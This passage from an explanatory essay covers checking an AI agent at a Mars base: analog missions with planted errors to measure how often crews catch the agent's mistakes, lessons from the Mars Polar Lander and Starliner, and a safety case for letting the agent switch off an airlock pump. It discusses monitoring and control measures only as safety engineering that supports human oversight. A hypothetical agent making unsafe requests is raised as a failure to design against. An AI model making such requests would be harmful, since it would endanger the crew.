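A longer analog mission could measure how often a crew catches an agent's mistakes, which would be more useful. Over 60 days, an agent could make 3,000 proposals, and researchers could plant errors in 60 of them, or 2%. If the crew caught 30, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 37% and 63%. Researchers would also count how many of the 2,940 correct proposals the crew refused or approved too late. Designers need both figures to decide whether requiring approval does more good than harm. Planting more errors would make the estimate more precise, but it would also make the crew more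 suspicious than they would be of a reliable agent.

An analog mission can also show whether people understand a refusal, mistake a suggestion for an order, or stop reading alerts by the second week. It can't make them believe that a mistake will kill them. Two weeks is also too short to develop the trust that builds up when an agent has been right for a year. The samples are small too. If seven people each carry out a procedure once without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 35%.

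### Two spacecraft that passed their reviews

The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) examined the loss of a lander whose software appears to have mistaken a signal from its unfolding legs for a landing. The board found "compelling evidence" that the descent engines had shut down early, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Without flight data to confirm this, it couldn't rule out other causes, such as rough ground or a damaged heat shield. If the board was right, the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour (80 km/h), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

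Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) lists inadequate software testing among the causes. More tests of the same kind might not have helped, because the written requirements didn't mention the false signals, so software that didn't handle them could pass every test based on those requirements. Testing the legs and the engine shutdown separately could also miss the fault, because the signal came in one phase of the descent and caused the damage in a later one.

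Engineers could have caught it by unfolding the real legs with their sensors connected to the flight software, continuing into a simulated descent, and checking that the engines were still running below 40 metres. A similar test at the Mars base would begin well before the pump request, when the power agent switches off a radio relay and the suit readings start to go stale. Thomas Young, who led a separate independent review of NASA's Mars programme, said that experienced oversight, sufficient testing and independent analysis can prevent such mistakes (SpaceNews).

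Earlier flights of Boeing's Starliner had given warnings before the crewed test in which thrusters failed near the space station. NASA released its investigation of that test in February 2026. According to the summary in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), the causes were a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the testing that shows a part will work in the conditions it will meet), leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. Nobody was hurt, but NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the cost and because the capsule lost manoeuvrability as it approached the station.

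Thrusters had also given trouble on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*. Two flights is a small sample, but if thrusters gave trouble on only 22% of flights, trouble on both would happen about one time in twenty, so a true rate below that would be surprising. A ground test that fired the thrusters in the pattern and at the temperatures of a real approach might have exposed the fault. Requiring engineers to explain each earlier failure and test the repair before a crew went aboard might also have exposed it.

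Such a review works only if the reviewers can stop the flight. Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies carrying crews sometimes overrode technical concerns about Starliner. NASA is now more cautious. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the next flight, planned for January 2027, will carry only cargo. Astronauts must wait until 2028 because the capsule needs further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). The managers of an AI-directed mission could face similar pressure to approve an agent because the launch date depends on it.

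### A skeleton safety case for one permission

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the airlock pump, the top claim might be: *while people are outside, the power team's agent may switch off the pump for up to 45 minutes without leaving anyone unable to get back inside in time.* The case would name the versions of the model, the check and the equipment to which it applies. It would then divide the claim into parts that people can test or dispute:

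| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers the ways an outage could trap someone | Two independent analyses, a search for unsafe combinations and an expert review | A near miss that matches no entry |
| The times in the constraint are right | Measured walks in suits, pump restarts and airlock cycles | Worn seals that slow the airlock |
| The agent rarely asks for an unsafe outage | 300 varied runs without an unsafe request | A new model version or new instructions |
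| The check refuses unsafe requests | 3,000 unsafe requests refused, tests at each limit and injected faults | A change to the code or the sensors |
| The pump restarts if the agent or the check fails | 300 restarts with the check's computer switched off; crew drills with the hand pump | A failed drill or a modified circuit |
| The crew respond as assumed | Analog missions with planted errors | A new crew member or a redesigned display |

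The safety case also needs the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. That person should be outside the power team and have the authority to refuse the risk.

A reviewer can look for the weakest point by looking for a single fault that would undermine several rows at once. Here, that fault is a suit reading that shows more time than the suit has. The agent then makes an unsafe request, the request passes the check, and the timer restarts the pump too late. In the earlier request, with a reading of 120 minutes and a ten-minute walk, the crew could still get in if the reading was up to 29 minutes too high. If a request only just passes the check, an error of more than five minutes would trap them.

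The designers could add a second, independent measurement of suit time. Until then, the reviewer could accept the permission with a larger margin. If tests showed that a suit never reads more than 20 minutes too high, raising the margin from 5 minutes to 25 would cover the error. The crew would then need 70 minutes left at the end of the outage, and the earlier request, which leaves 74, would still pass.
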